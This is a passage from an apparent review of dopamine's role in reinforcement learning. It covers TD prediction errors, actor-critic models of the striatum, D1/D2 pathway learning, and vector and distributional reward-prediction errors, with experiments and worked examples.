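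To test whether this part of the striatum also matters for real rewards, the researchers trained thirsty mice to expect water after an odour. They then injected the lateral nucleus accumbens with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The dopamine neurons responded less to the odour and much more to the water that followed it. Their response to unexpected water did not change.

The equation gives the same result, because without V the odour no longer predicts reward and there is no expectation to subtract from the reward. Responses to new odours stayed the same in the four mice tested with them, so the drug had not simply made the neurons less responsive to smells. The drug altered the mice's mouth movements, but by similar amounts for expected and unexpected water, so movement cannot explain the difference between the two.

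Muscimol silences every kind of neuron in the area, so this test alone does not isolate the role of the D1 cells. But together with the stimulation patterns, it is strong evidence that the ventral striatum supplies a value signal and that the pathway to the dopamine neurons turns it into a TD error. It is still unknown how much this circuit contributes to learning outside such simple tasks.

### Dopamine ramps

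In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens can rise steadily as an animal approaches a fully expected reward. The standard theory predicts no such rise, because the error is zero at every step once the values are learned. With γ = 0.9, for example, the learned values on the way to a reward of 10 are 6.6, 7.3, 8.1, 9 and 10, and none of these steps produces an error. Some researchers concluded that dopamine reflects value itself, or motivation.

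Supporters of TD learning reply that the ramp is still a prediction error if value rises more steeply near the goal than the theory normally assumes (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). For example, if the values on the way to the goal are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the discount factor is 0.9, the errors rise from 0.8 to 1.6 to 3.2.

Supporters of this reply still have to explain why learning never removes the ramp, because repeated positive errors should raise the earlier values until it disappears. One possibility is that the critic estimates value from distance to the goal, using a formula too simple to fit the correct value curve.

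Using an upward ramp of laser pulses, Campbell and colleagues showed that the circuit they studied can turn a rising input into a raised dopamine signal. But with their estimate of γ, value would have to almost double every second to keep the error above zero. Recordings made while animals approach a goal could test whether natural value signals rise that fast.

### Performance and precision

If dopamine reflects motivation, its main function might be to regulate an animal's current behavior, such as how vigorously it moves. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, notes that recent single-neuron recordings link part of the supposed learning signal to ongoing performance.

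The two roles are compatible. Schultz and colleagues had already suggested that the same δ could both train the brain and guide the next action, with an animal continuing on its course while δ is positive and trying something new when it is not. The unblocking experiment also shows that dopamine does more than affect performance. Stimulation did not change the rats' behaviour during the four days of training with sound and light, but a difference appeared a day later, when the laser was off. In Campbell and colleagues' experiment, the learned dopamine responses appeared even in mice whose movements after the odour did not detectably change.

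Active inference offers another interpretation of dopamine. In this theory, the brain perceives and acts to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its sensory input. The brain gives each prediction error a weight, called precision, which is higher when it is more confident in the information concerned. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, link dopamine to precision in choosing actions, and the chemical messengers acetylcholine and noradrenaline to precision in the senses and in prior beliefs.

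Simple conditioning does little to separate the precision account from TD learning, because a light that predicts juice raises both the expected reward and confidence about what to do. Blocking is more informative. If dopamine only weights the error, it can't produce learning when the tone already predicts the sugar perfectly, because the error is zero whatever the weight. To explain unblocking, the precision account would need either some remaining error for dopamine to amplify or a further role for dopamine. A more direct test would change an animal's confidence while keeping expected reward constant.

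### Learning backwards from rewards

The most developed rival reverses the direction of learning. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps animals to work out what causes a reward by looking back from it. In their model, ANCCR (Adjusted Net Contingency of Causal Relations), the animal stores how often a cue came before a reward, and then calculates how often a reward will follow the cue:

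P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and 10 rewards arrive, each after a tone. The animal's backward memory is that a tone preceded every reward, and its forward prediction is that a reward follows 10% of tones. If the rewards stop, the forward prediction falls to zero, but the backward memory remains because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives. This would explain why animals relearn a forgotten association so quickly.

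Supporters of the prediction-error account explain fast relearning differently. In their "latent cause" models, an animal that stops getting rewards infers that it is in a new situation. It learns new values for that situation and keeps the old ones, which it can reuse when rewards return.

In a preprint, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, set the two explanations against each other. Mice learned that sugar followed each of two tones, A and B, half the time. The researchers then stopped rewarding A in one of several ways, stopped rewarding B, and finally restored the original rewards:

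| While tone A went unrewarded | Relearning of A |
|---|---|
| No rewards at all | Within a few trials |
| Tone B still brought rewards | As slow as the first learning |
| Tone B still brought rewards, but a laser suppressed dopamine when they arrived | Fast |
| Five days of A without rewards, then days of rewarded B alone | Slow |

ANCCR predicts all four results. Rewards that arrive without A weaken the memory that A comes before reward, if dopamine is present to permit the change. The last row is the hardest for latent cause models to explain. Rewards given without A erased the old memory even though they came days after the mice had stopped responding to A. According to these models, the mice should have stored that memory safely, because they had stopped responding under the same conditions as the first group.

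One latent cause model reproduced the first two results but not the third, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this failure might be due to details of how the model was built. They designed the fourth condition to avoid that problem. The same team developed ANCCR, ran the tests and simulated the rival models, so replication by other laboratories would be valuable.

A 2026 paper, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, challenges the assumption of a fixed learning rate. In mice, the amount learned from each reward was proportional to the time since the previous one. A mouse that gets 6 rewards in an hour would therefore learn as much as a mouse that gets 60. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate α would learn more from the 60 rewards. It could match the mice if α grew with the interval between rewards, but the equation for δ doesn't require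 this. The paper's retrospective model accounts for the effect of the interval.

Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, also treat the spacing of events as central. They propose that learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when a reward will come, and find that the dopamine response to cues reflects the amount of information. A tone five seconds before food gives a lot of information if food comes every ten minutes, but very little if it comes every ten seconds.

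These results challenge TD learning as a theory of what animals remember more than they challenge the subtraction that Campbell and colleagues found. The subtraction appeared in untrained mice, which had no association to look back on. A brain could compute δ in this circuit and still use a learning rate, or a form of memory, that the standard TD rule leaves out.

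## The striatum as the actor

Dopamine axons reach nearly all of the striatum, so one part could learn values from the TD error while another learned actions from it. The computer scientist Andrew Barto proposed an actor-critic scheme of this kind in 1995. That same year, Houk, Adams and Barto proposed the version that Doya later adopted, in which the striosomes are the critic and the matrix is the actor.

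*Actor–critic models of the basal ganglia* (Joel, Niv and Ruppin, 2002) describes how that critic was supposed to produce δ. In this model, striosomes excite the dopamine neurons briefly through an indirect route, which adds the value of the new state. They also inhibit the same neurons directly and for longer, which subtracts the value of the old state. A third input, from the hypothalamus, signals the reward. The proposed inhibition is too slow and drawn out to explain why dopamine neurons pause at the exact moment when expected juice fails to arrive.

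A rival version puts the critic in the ventral striatum and the actor in the dorsal striatum. Researchers can test this version in people, because brain scanners can tell these two regions apart but cannot pick out striosomes.

### Taking the choice out of the task

*Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning* (O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues, 2004) compared a task that needs both a critic and an actor with one that needs only a critic. In the first, people in a scanner chose between two abstract patterns. One gave them fruit juice 60% of the time and the other 30%. In the second, a computer made the choice and the participants only reported which pattern it had picked. They could still learn to predict juice, but they had no choices to improve. Trials with a tasteless liquid controlled for the mouth movements of drinking.

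Activity in the ventral striatum followed the model's prediction error in both tasks. In the anterior caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, activity followed the error only when the participants chose for themselves, and the difference between the tasks was significant. This is the expected result if the ventral striatum is the critic and the dorsal striatum is the actor. But the scanner measures blood oxygen, and a match with the error signal doesn't show that the caudate stores a policy.

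*Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007) reports that, in rats, the ventral striatum was critical for learning a skill, while the dorsal striatum mattered for performing it but not for learning it. A dorsal striatum that only performs would not fit the actor role well, because the actor in a standard actor-critic system has to change during learning. The paper calls the ventral striatum a "director" instead of a critic.

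### Doubts about a ventral critic

Joel and colleagues reviewed the critic models available in 2002 and concluded that their assumptions were inconsistent with the known anatomy of the basal ganglia. One model, for instance, placed the critic's learning in the connections from the striatum to the substantia nigra, where nobody had found evidence of lasting plasticity. Campbell and colleagues' later experiments address part of this criticism. The excitatory phase of their filter comes before the inhibitory phase, as Houk, Adams and Barto had assumed.

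A preprint by Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, raises a newer difficulty. Mice turned a wheel left or right. One direction produced a particular sound 70% of the time and the other 10%. After the sound, the mice could lick a spout to receive a one-second burst of stimulation to their VTA dopamine neurons. The two probabilities occasionally swapped without warning, and the mice adjusted.

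The researchers fitted versions of Q-learning, an actor-critic model and REINFORCE to the choices. Q-learning learns a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a), while REINFORCE adjusts a policy directly from outcomes. All the models fitted about equally well, and simulations confirmed that they could not be distinguished using this task. The choices alone therefore do not support the actor-critic account over its rivals.

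The recordings were more informative. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues used the best-fitting Q-learning model to estimate values on each trial, then looked for those values in the activity of 5,109 cells from eight mice. In the middle part of the caudoputamen, which makes up most of the mouse's dorsal striatum, 27.3% of cells reflected the value of an action, compared with only 13.6% in the nucleus accumbens. Cells that reflected the value of the state, which a critic should hold, were also least common in the nucleus accumbens.

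In the middle caudoputamen, cells towards the lower, inner side reflected the state's value more strongly, and cells towards the upper, outer side reflected the difference in value between the two actions. This resembles a division between critic and actor, although the standard account assigns both areas to the actor.

The ventral striatum could still be a critic. A minority of cells could be enough to supply V, and Campbell and colleagues' silencing experiment is evidence that the nucleus accumbens does so. The mice on the wheel were also working for an unusual reward, and seem to have valued the sound more than the stimulation. Even so, the results suggest that the critic is not confined to the ventral striatum. The dorsal striatum also receives errors about more than rewards and actions. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo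 and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in rats, dopamine in both regions also followed errors in predicting neutral cues.

### Opposite learning rules in the two pathways

The actor's side of the theory has to explain why the dorsal striatum has two kinds of output cell. D1 neurons begin the direct pathway and promote actions, while D2 neurons begin the indirect pathway and suppress them. Their connections from the cortex also learn in opposite ways. In both, a connection changes only if the cortical cell and the striatal cell have been active together. For D1 neurons it then strengthens when dopamine rises, and for D2 neurons it strengthens when dopamine falls. In the simplest form:

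change in D1 connection ∝ δ × D1 activity × cortical input

change in D2 connection ∝ −δ × D2 activity × cortical input

In this arrangement, one pathway learns from success and the other from disappointing outcomes. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows that this arrangement fails when combined with the usual account of which cells are active.

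In that picture, when the office worker turns left at the street door, the active cells are the D1 neurons that promote "left" and the D2 neurons that suppress "right". If the noodle bar is shut, dopamine falls, and the D2 rule strengthens the connections onto the active D2 neurons, which suppress "right". The next day the worker is less likely to turn right to the bakery, even though the left turn failed.

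The D1 neurons for "left" may partly correct this, because a fall in dopamine can weaken their connections. To see whether that is enough, let every connection start at 1 and change by 0.1 when its cell is active, and let the preference for an action be its D1 strength minus its D2 strength. After one wasted left turn, the preferences are:

| Cells active after the choice | Cells that learn from the dopamine dip | Preference for left | Preference for right |
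|---|---|---|---|
| D1 for left, D2 for right | D2 only | 0 | −0.1 |
| D1 for left, D2 for right | D1 and D2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| D1 for left, D2 for left | D2 only | −0.1 | 0 |
| D1 for left, D2 for left | D1 and D2 | −0.2 | 0 |

With the usual pattern of activity, the worker either learns to favour the wrong turn or learns nothing about which to take. Lindsey and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Their standard model learned a two-choice task when correct choices were rewarded, but not when the only feedback was punishment for wrong ones. Very slow learning in the D2 neurons would avoid the problem, but earlier experiments suggest that the indirect pathway contributes substantially to learning.

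### A copy of the command

The last two rows of the table show the solution that Lindsey and colleagues propose. Once the brain has selected an action, the striatum receives an efference copy, a duplicate of the motor command. This copy excites both the D1 neurons that promote the action and the D2 neurons that suppress it. The fall in dopamine then strengthens the D2 connections that suppress "left".

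It seems strange to excite the cells that suppress an action while the animal is performing it. But the copy adds the same amount to both groups, so D1 minus D2 stays the same and the choice is undisturbed. Subtracting the second learning rule above from the first gives

change in (D1 − D2) ∝ δ × (D1 + D2)

for a fixed cortical input. The difference between the two groups selects the action, and their sum determines how much the striatum learns about it. The two signals can be present at the same time without interfering.

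To test the idea, Lindsey and colleagues reanalysed recordings from mice moving freely in an open arena, whose behaviour software had divided into short, repeated movements. The data included 653 D1 neurons and 794 D2 neurons, most of them from mice in which only one type was recorded. Just before a movement, the D1 neurons associated with it were more active than at baseline, and the associated D2 neurons were less active. During the movement, activity rose in both types. The same pattern appeared in four mice in which both types were recorded simultaneously. Under the usual account, D2 neurons would instead be active whenever the animal is *not* performing their action.

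The recordings support the predicted pattern of activity, but they don't show where the later rise comes from or whether it causes learning. The model also requires the copy to reach exactly the right cells, through connections that don't change with reward. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has conclusively demonstrated either condition.

### OpAL* and the use of two actors

Even if both pathways can learn correctly, a single actor that stored one preference for each action might do just as well. Jaskir and Frank, in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*, argue that two are better, using a model called OpAL*. It has a critic and two actors, G ("Go") for the D1 pathway and N ("No Go") for the D2 pathway. After each choice the model updates only the chosen action:

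G ← G + αGδ

N ← N − αNδ

The full model also rescales the error and lowers the learning rate α as uncertainty about its surroundings falls. Unlike a standard actor, it uses the current strength to calculate that strength's update. With α = 0.1 and three errors of +1 in a row, G grows from 1 to 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, in ever larger steps, while N shrinks to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, in ever smaller ones. G therefore becomes good at distinguishing among actions that often succeed, and N among those that often fail.

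OpAL* exploits this by using dopamine in a second way. A "meta-critic" estimates how often rewards come in the environment as a whole. The model then raises the dopamine level at the time of choice if rewards are plentiful, which gives G more weight, and lowers it if they are scarce, which gives N more weight.

Scarce rewards are hard for an ordinary learner. Suppose the best option pays off 30% of the time and the others 20%. Choosing the best option usually brings no reward, so its estimated value drops and the learner switches to another. In simulations, Jaskir and Frank compared OpAL* with a version that always weighted G and N equally and with a second version whose updates to G and N left out their current strength. OpAL* did better across a wide range of settings, most clearly when rewards were scarce and there were many options. But it had no significant advantage over the second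 version in the simplest scarce-reward task after 1,000 trials.

OpAL* and the model of Lindsey and colleagues address different problems. OpAL* updates only the chosen action, and the efference copy is one way a brain could do this. The simulations described here use single choices with immediate rewards, so they don't show whether two actors help in longer tasks, where the reward comes only several steps after the action.

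### Learning from actions that the striatum did not choose

The motor cortex and the cerebellum can also drive movement without the basal ganglia. If the striatum is an actor, it must therefore often learn from actions selected by other parts of the brain. In reinforcement learning, this is called off-policy learning, where a learner improves its own policy using behaviour produced by a different one.

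A standard actor-critic system is on-policy. Its critic estimates the value of a state given how the whole animal behaves, which may differ from what would happen if the striatum were in charge. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2022), in *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies*, proposed a remedy that adds one term to the dopamine signal:

δ⁺ = δ + (distance between the action taken and the actor's usual action)² / σ²

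The added term, called "action surprise", is weighted by σ. The term follows from a form of Q-learning that assumes an action is worth less the further it is from the actor's usual action.

Suppose the critic values a state at 8, and the motor cortex drives an unusual action whose value under this formula is only 5. If the outcome is worth 8, the ordinary error is 0 and the actor learns nothing. The new error is 3, because the outcome was better than predicted for that action, so the actor shifts towards it.

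Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar tested the idea on two simulated tasks, moving to a target in an open space and reaching with a two-jointed arm. When an outside controller made every movement, the models with an ordinary error failed every time. The model with action surprise learned both tasks, even from a controller that moved at random. It also did slightly better than the ordinary model when there was no outside controller.

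The theory could explain the dopamine activity that accompanies movement, which some researchers treat as separate from learning. The surprise term should be the same for any two equally unexpected movements. It should usually be largest when a movement begins, and it should shrink with practice as the actor learns to predict the animal's actions. In an earlier experiment, dopamine activity during lever presses did decline as animals practised.

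In the 2025 paper, Lindsey and colleagues looked for a related pattern in dopamine recordings from the dorsolateral striatum of 14 freely moving mice. If dopamine depends on action values, its level when a mouse goes from one movement to another should reflect how likely that transition was. A Q-learning model fitted to the dopamine signal predicted the transitions better than a model based only on the values of states. This is indirect evidence for off-policy learning, since the recordings don't show which movements the striatum had selected.

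### A teaching signal without reward

If dopamine carried only how surprising an action was and no reward error, the actor's rule would train the actor to copy whatever the animal does. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) reports such a signal in the tail of the striatum, the rearmost part. An action prediction error is the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's state predicted it, regardless of reward. If a mouse goes left on half the trials with a certain sound, a left turn after that sound might produce an error of 0.5. When it goes left on 90% of those trials, the error falls to 0.1.

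The mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and went to a port on the left or right for water. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved like an RPE. In the tail it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording, and several results suggest that this was more than a movement signal:

- It shrank as the mice learned, even after allowing for changes in speed and turning.
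- It was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice after the same sound on the previous trial.
- It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound.
- It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

Artificially releasing dopamine in the tail of the striatum as the mice made a choice gradually made them more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound. Releasing it when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice did not seek out or avoid places where they received the stimulation.

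A learner that only repeats its past choices cannot discover which port has the water, and in a simulation by Greenstreet and colleagues it kept choosing at random. When it was paired with an ordinary actor-critic system, it repeated the choices that reward had already made common, and the two learned faster together than the actor-critic system did alone. Results in mice were consistent with this sequence. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum made no significant difference early in training, and its effects became consistent only after the mice were choosing correctly on more than about 65% of trials. In the model, control could also shift completely to the tail, but only if the reward-trained actor's connections decayed over time.

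This could explain why the rats kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer wanted. A circuit trained by repetition holds no information about the pellets' value, so making the pellets unpleasant does not change the circuit.

The claim that the signal is free of value calls for some caution. Greenstreet and colleagues left out eight mice whose recordings showed responses to reward, because they thought the probes had probably missed the tail. Their statistical model also explained only 5.5% of the variation in a typical recording from the tail, compared with 31.3% in the ventral striatum. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw this in their own mice too. Separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the threat signal and the value-free signal.

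### An actor among several

In a standard actor-critic program, the agent does whatever the actor picks. The striatum also influences choices, but it does not determine them alone. In trained mice, silencing D1 neurons in the tail of the striatum pushed choices in the opposite direction from silencing D2 neurons. In Pan-Vazquez and colleagues' recordings, the motor cortex carried the clearest information about which way the mouse turned the wheel, while the middle caudoputamen carried more information about each turn's value. This pattern fits Jaskir and Frank's account, in which the cortex proposes actions and the basal ganglia favour some of them.

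Joel and colleagues propose a smaller role for the striatum. They suggest that the basal ganglia compress the huge input from the cortex, keeping more of what has led to reward, and that this helps the frontal cortex select rewarded plans and actions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also places the actor in the cortex. Circuits in the brainstem also control some basic actions, such as swallowing.

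The brain region that controls a skill can also change with practice. Some skills depend on the motor cortex while an animal is learning them and on the basal ganglia afterwards. The 2007 rat paper argues that a well-practised skill later becomes a habit that no longer depends on the basal ganglia.

"Actor" is therefore a fair name for the dorsal striatum if it means a place that stores a learned policy and adjusts it with dopamine, but it is misleading if it implies that the striatum decides the animal's actions. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recording dopamine during actions that other regions are known to drive could separate the two meanings. If the striatum is an off-policy actor, dopamine should rise during those actions, because the striatum's own policy gives them a low value.

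## One reward signal or many: differences among dopamine neurons

Recordings from different dopamine neurons often differ by more than noise, which suggests that the neurons don't all broadcast the single error, δ, of a standard actor-critic program. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, dopamine neurons that project to different regions have different genetic profiles and patterns of activity, and many don't resemble an RPE. They also seem to differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. The RPE pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the VTA to the ventral striatum, but even VTA neurons differ from one another in a complicated task.

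### What single neurons carried in a virtual maze

Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, trained 20 mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White towers appeared briefly on either side of the main corridor. If the mouse turned towards the side with more towers, it got a drop of water. If it turned the other way, it got a tone and a three-second timeout. The mice chose correctly on about 78% of trials. Through a lens implanted above the VTA, the researchers imaged 303 dopamine neurons, of which 284 responded to at least one of six variables:

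| Variable | Share of the 303 neurons |
|---|---|
| Reward at the end of the trial | 77% |
| Movement (speed, acceleration or direction of view) | 45% |
| Outcome of the previous trial | 31% |
| Position in the corridor | 30% |
| Towers | 25% |
| Whether the coming choice would be correct | 23% |

Many neurons appear in more than one row. The analysis sorted the neurons into five groups, each most sensitive to a different variable while the mouse was running down the corridor, and neurons in the same group tended to lie near one another. The groups responded much more alike when the reward arrived. The response to water was larger after a difficult trial and after an unrewarded one, as an RPE should be, but the typical difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Neither effect was significant in one group.

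The neurons also had more in common than the table shows. On average, the six variables explained 25.7% of the variation in a neuron's activity. When Engelhard and colleagues added the shared activity of the other simultaneously imaged neurons, the figure rose to 50.7%. Common inputs or electrical connections between neighbouring neurons could produce this shared activity.

### Errors built from parts of the state

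According to The Transmitter, Engelhard took the confusing results to Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, who advised him to fit them to the standard RPE model. The two then worked on a new version of that model, which Lee, Engelhard and colleagues set out in *A vector reward prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*.

In a rich environment, a critic cannot store a separate number for every state. It usually describes the state by a list of features and adds up what each one contributes to the value:

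V = V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N

In the new model, a dopamine neuron receives only part of this sum, together with a share of the reward. In the simplest form, with one neuron for each feature,

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

Adding these errors over all N neurons gives r + γV(next) − V(now), which is the ordinary TD error.

Suppose the office worker's critic uses two features, her position and the smell of broth. Once her values have settled at 9 for the street and 10 for the counter, they might divide like this:

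| | Position | Smell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the street | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Value at the counter | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Error on reaching the counter | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Error when the noodles arrive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error if the kitchen is shut | −5 | −5 | −10 |

Nothing unexpected happens when she reaches the counter, so the total error is zero. But a researcher who recorded only the smell neuron would see a burst and might conclude that the neuron signals smells. Every neuron gets an equal share of the reward, however. The model's neurons therefore respond differently from one another in the corridor but similarly to the water, as in the mice.

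The algebra does not show that the brain adds the errors together. If dopamine from many neurons mixes where it is released, learning proceeds as in a standard critic. If each neuron's dopamine updates only its own feature's value, that value comes to predict the feature's share of the reward, regardless of what the other features predict. An added cue would then produce its own error, and blocking would not occur. Because blocking does occur, the feature-specific account needs at least some mixing.

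The model also predicts that dopamine neurons share the preferences of the striatal cells that supply their inputs. In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) found a pattern consistent with this. Their mice learned to turn a wheel to centre a striped image that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Before training, and without rewards, dopamine axons in the dorsomedial striatum already responded to images on the opposite side. The response didn't fade over 25 presentations, so it was probably not a reaction to novelty. Mice with stronger early responses went on to learn more about images on that side. Stimulating the axons as those images appeared improved the mice's choices.

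A feature-specific error can appear before any reward only if the feature starts out with some value. This initial value would help a circuit learn simple associations quickly, but might hinder learning when reward depends on a combination of features. Alternatively, the visual signal could come from the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, without passing through a value estimate.

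Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, found a similar division of labour with a different method. They simulated a fly's mushroom body with 20 dopamine neurons and used gradient descent to adjust the connections driving those neurons until the network behaved correctly, without specifying what any dopamine neuron should signal. After freezing those connections, they gave the network new odours, which it could learn about only through dopamine-dependent changes. It learned which odours preceded reward or punishment, and it could unlearn an association or transfer it from one odour to another. Individual dopamine neurons responded to a mixture of things, while a reward prediction error appeared as a pattern across the population.

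However, detailed errors need not come from dopamine neurons. In *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits*, Oemisch, Westendorff and colleagues (2019) recorded 1,960 cells in the frontal cortex and striatum while two monkeys learned which colour would bring juice. In 80% of the cells that followed an RPE, the signal depended on a feature of the chosen image, such as its colour. These feature-specific signals built up about a tenth of a second later than the general ones, so a general error could arrive first and then combine locally with a record of what the monkey had attended to.

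### Optimistic and pessimistic value estimates

Another explanation is that dopamine neurons differ in what they expect. An ordinary critic learns the average future reward, so it gives the same value to a certain reward of 5 and to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Distributional reinforcement learning, which engineers developed for AI agents, keeps many estimates that together describe the range of possible rewards. Each estimate has its own error and two learning rates:

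Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺δᵢ if δᵢ is positive

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻δᵢ if δᵢ is negative

An estimate that learns faster from good news than from bad settles above the average. For the gamble between 10 and nothing, with δᵢ = r − Vᵢ, three estimates might settle as follows:

| α⁺ | α⁻ | Settled value | Error after 10 | Error after 0 | Error after a surprise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | +7.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
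| 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.5 | +2.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 |

In the first row, a win raises the estimate by 0.1 × 7.5 and a loss lowers it by 0.3 × 2.5. Both changes equal 0.75, so they cancel on average. If the reward were always 5, all three estimates would settle at 5. The spread between the estimates therefore contains information about risk that is missing from an average.

If the last column is right, the same reward should excite pessimistic neurons and inhibit optimistic ones. The researchers who proposed this model in 2020 found such a pattern in the mouse VTA. In one mouse with 16 recorded cells, a five-microlitre drop raised the firing of some cells above their resting rate and lowered that of others below it. Neurons that needed a larger reward before their firing rose also tended to respond more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones, as the asymmetric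 rule requires. Adding noise to an ordinary RPE did not reproduce this relationship.

*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same link in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region. It also found that neurons differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors, so the evidence there covers learning as well as settled values. In the striatum, Adam Lowet and colleagues reported in 2025 that D1 neurons in mice mainly encode the upper part of the range of rewards and D2 neurons the lower part. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that this kind of coding is specialised among neurons that project to different parts of the striatum.

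Distributional learning requires more specific wiring than feature-specific errors do, because each error has to reach mainly the value estimate that produced it. In simulations, it still works with a good deal of mixing, but it fails if the link between errors and their estimates is lost entirely.

In one of the models in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, D1 and D2 neurons have separate sets of values but share a single error, δ, computed from the sum of those values. Suppose the D1 values use the learning rates in the bottom row of the table and the D2 values use those in the top row. For the same gamble, the sum settles at 5, so the error is either +5 or −5. The D1 value then rises by an average of 0.5 per trial, and the D2 value falls by the same amount. The two values keep moving apart unless something else, such as gradual decay,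 stops them.

### Several kinds of reward

Feature-specific and distributional errors can both work with a single kind of reward. But an animal needs food, water and safety, and adding their values into one total loses the differences between them. For example, a place with food worth 5 and a danger worth −5 has the same total as an empty room. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats, so that region could learn to avoid the danger while other regions retain what they have learned about the food.

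Beren Millidge and colleagues proposed a scheme called reward bases, in which the brain keeps a separate value function for each kind of reward. For food and water,

δ_food = r_food + γV_food(next) − V_food(now)

δ_water = r_water + γV_water(next) − V_water(now)

At the moment of choice, the brain adds the values together with weights that depend on current need:

V = m_food × V_food + m_water × V_water

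Suppose the noodle bar has a food value of 8 and a water value of 2, and a juice stall has a food value of 1 and a water value of 7. When the office worker is hungry and only slightly thirsty, with weights of 1 for food and 0.5 for water, the noodle bar is worth 9 and the stall 4.5. After a salty meal, the weights might be 0.1 and 1, which makes the noodle bar worth 2.8 and the stall 7.1, so her preference reverses. This immediate change in how an outcome is valued, without relearning by trial, is called revaluation.

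Dudhabhate and Costa describe evidence that the dopamine response to a food falls immediately when that food is made less desirable. A model could reproduce that result only if the weights affected the errors as well as the choice. But if a full animal's weight for food reduced its food errors to zero, the animal would learn nothing about where food was until it became hungry again.

Other experiments changed the kind of reward but not its value. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus*, recorded dopamine neurons in the rat VTA while they changed either the number of drops in a reward or its flavour. Firing rose briefly after extra drops, as expected, but it also rose when only the flavour changed. If a rat values both flavours equally, a critic that tracks only total value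 computes no error when the flavour changes. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, report that groups of dopamine neurons also carry information about what the unexpected event was.

A separate value function for each flavour could still explain these results, because switching flavours would produce a negative error for one and a positive error for the other. This explanation does not apply when the unexpected event is not a reward.

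### Learning that one neutral event follows another

In sensory preconditioning, an animal learns a connection between two events before either has any importance. A rat first hears sound A followed by sound B several times, with no reward. The experimenter then pairs B with food, without playing A. When the rat hears A again, it looks for food, although A has never been paired with food.

A simple TD learner could not do this. In the first stage, the reward and all the values are zero, so δ is zero and no values change. In the second stage, B gains value, but A is absent, so its value stays at zero. The rat seems to have learned that A leads to B, which is the kind of knowledge a world model contains, and later combined it with the knowledge that B leads to food.

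*Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations* (2017) reports that dopamine contributes to the first stage. Blocking also occurs with neutral events, and activating dopamine neurons restored the blocked learning, much as it did in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment with sugar.

These stimulation experiments show that dopamine can promote such learning, but not that it normally signals prediction errors about neutral events. It might simply make the brain more ready to learn. Costa and colleagues therefore measured natural dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum of 14 rats. The rats heard sound A followed by B, and C followed by D, without food. Dopamine rose at every sound at first. With repetition, the responses shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which came without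 warning.

Two more groups of rats helped rule out simpler explanations. In five rats, the researchers reversed the order of the sounds, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D, which had nearly disappeared, returned at once. In six other rats, they swapped the pairings, so that D followed A and B followed C. The response to the second sound rose again, even though both sounds were familiar and the rats had reason to expect some sound at that moment. This response took up to three seconds to develop, and Costa and colleagues suggest that the rats needed time to tell the new sound from the expected one.

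In the final test, six rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in inferring value, visited the food port more in response to A than to C, but A did not produce more dopamine. In eight other rats, a drug switched this area off. These rats did not favour A over C, although they still responded to B, and their dopamine response to A in the nucleus accumbens was smaller. The lack of a dopamine difference between A and C in the first group does not undermine the finding of errors in the earlier stage, but it leaves the link between inferred value and dopamine release uncertain.

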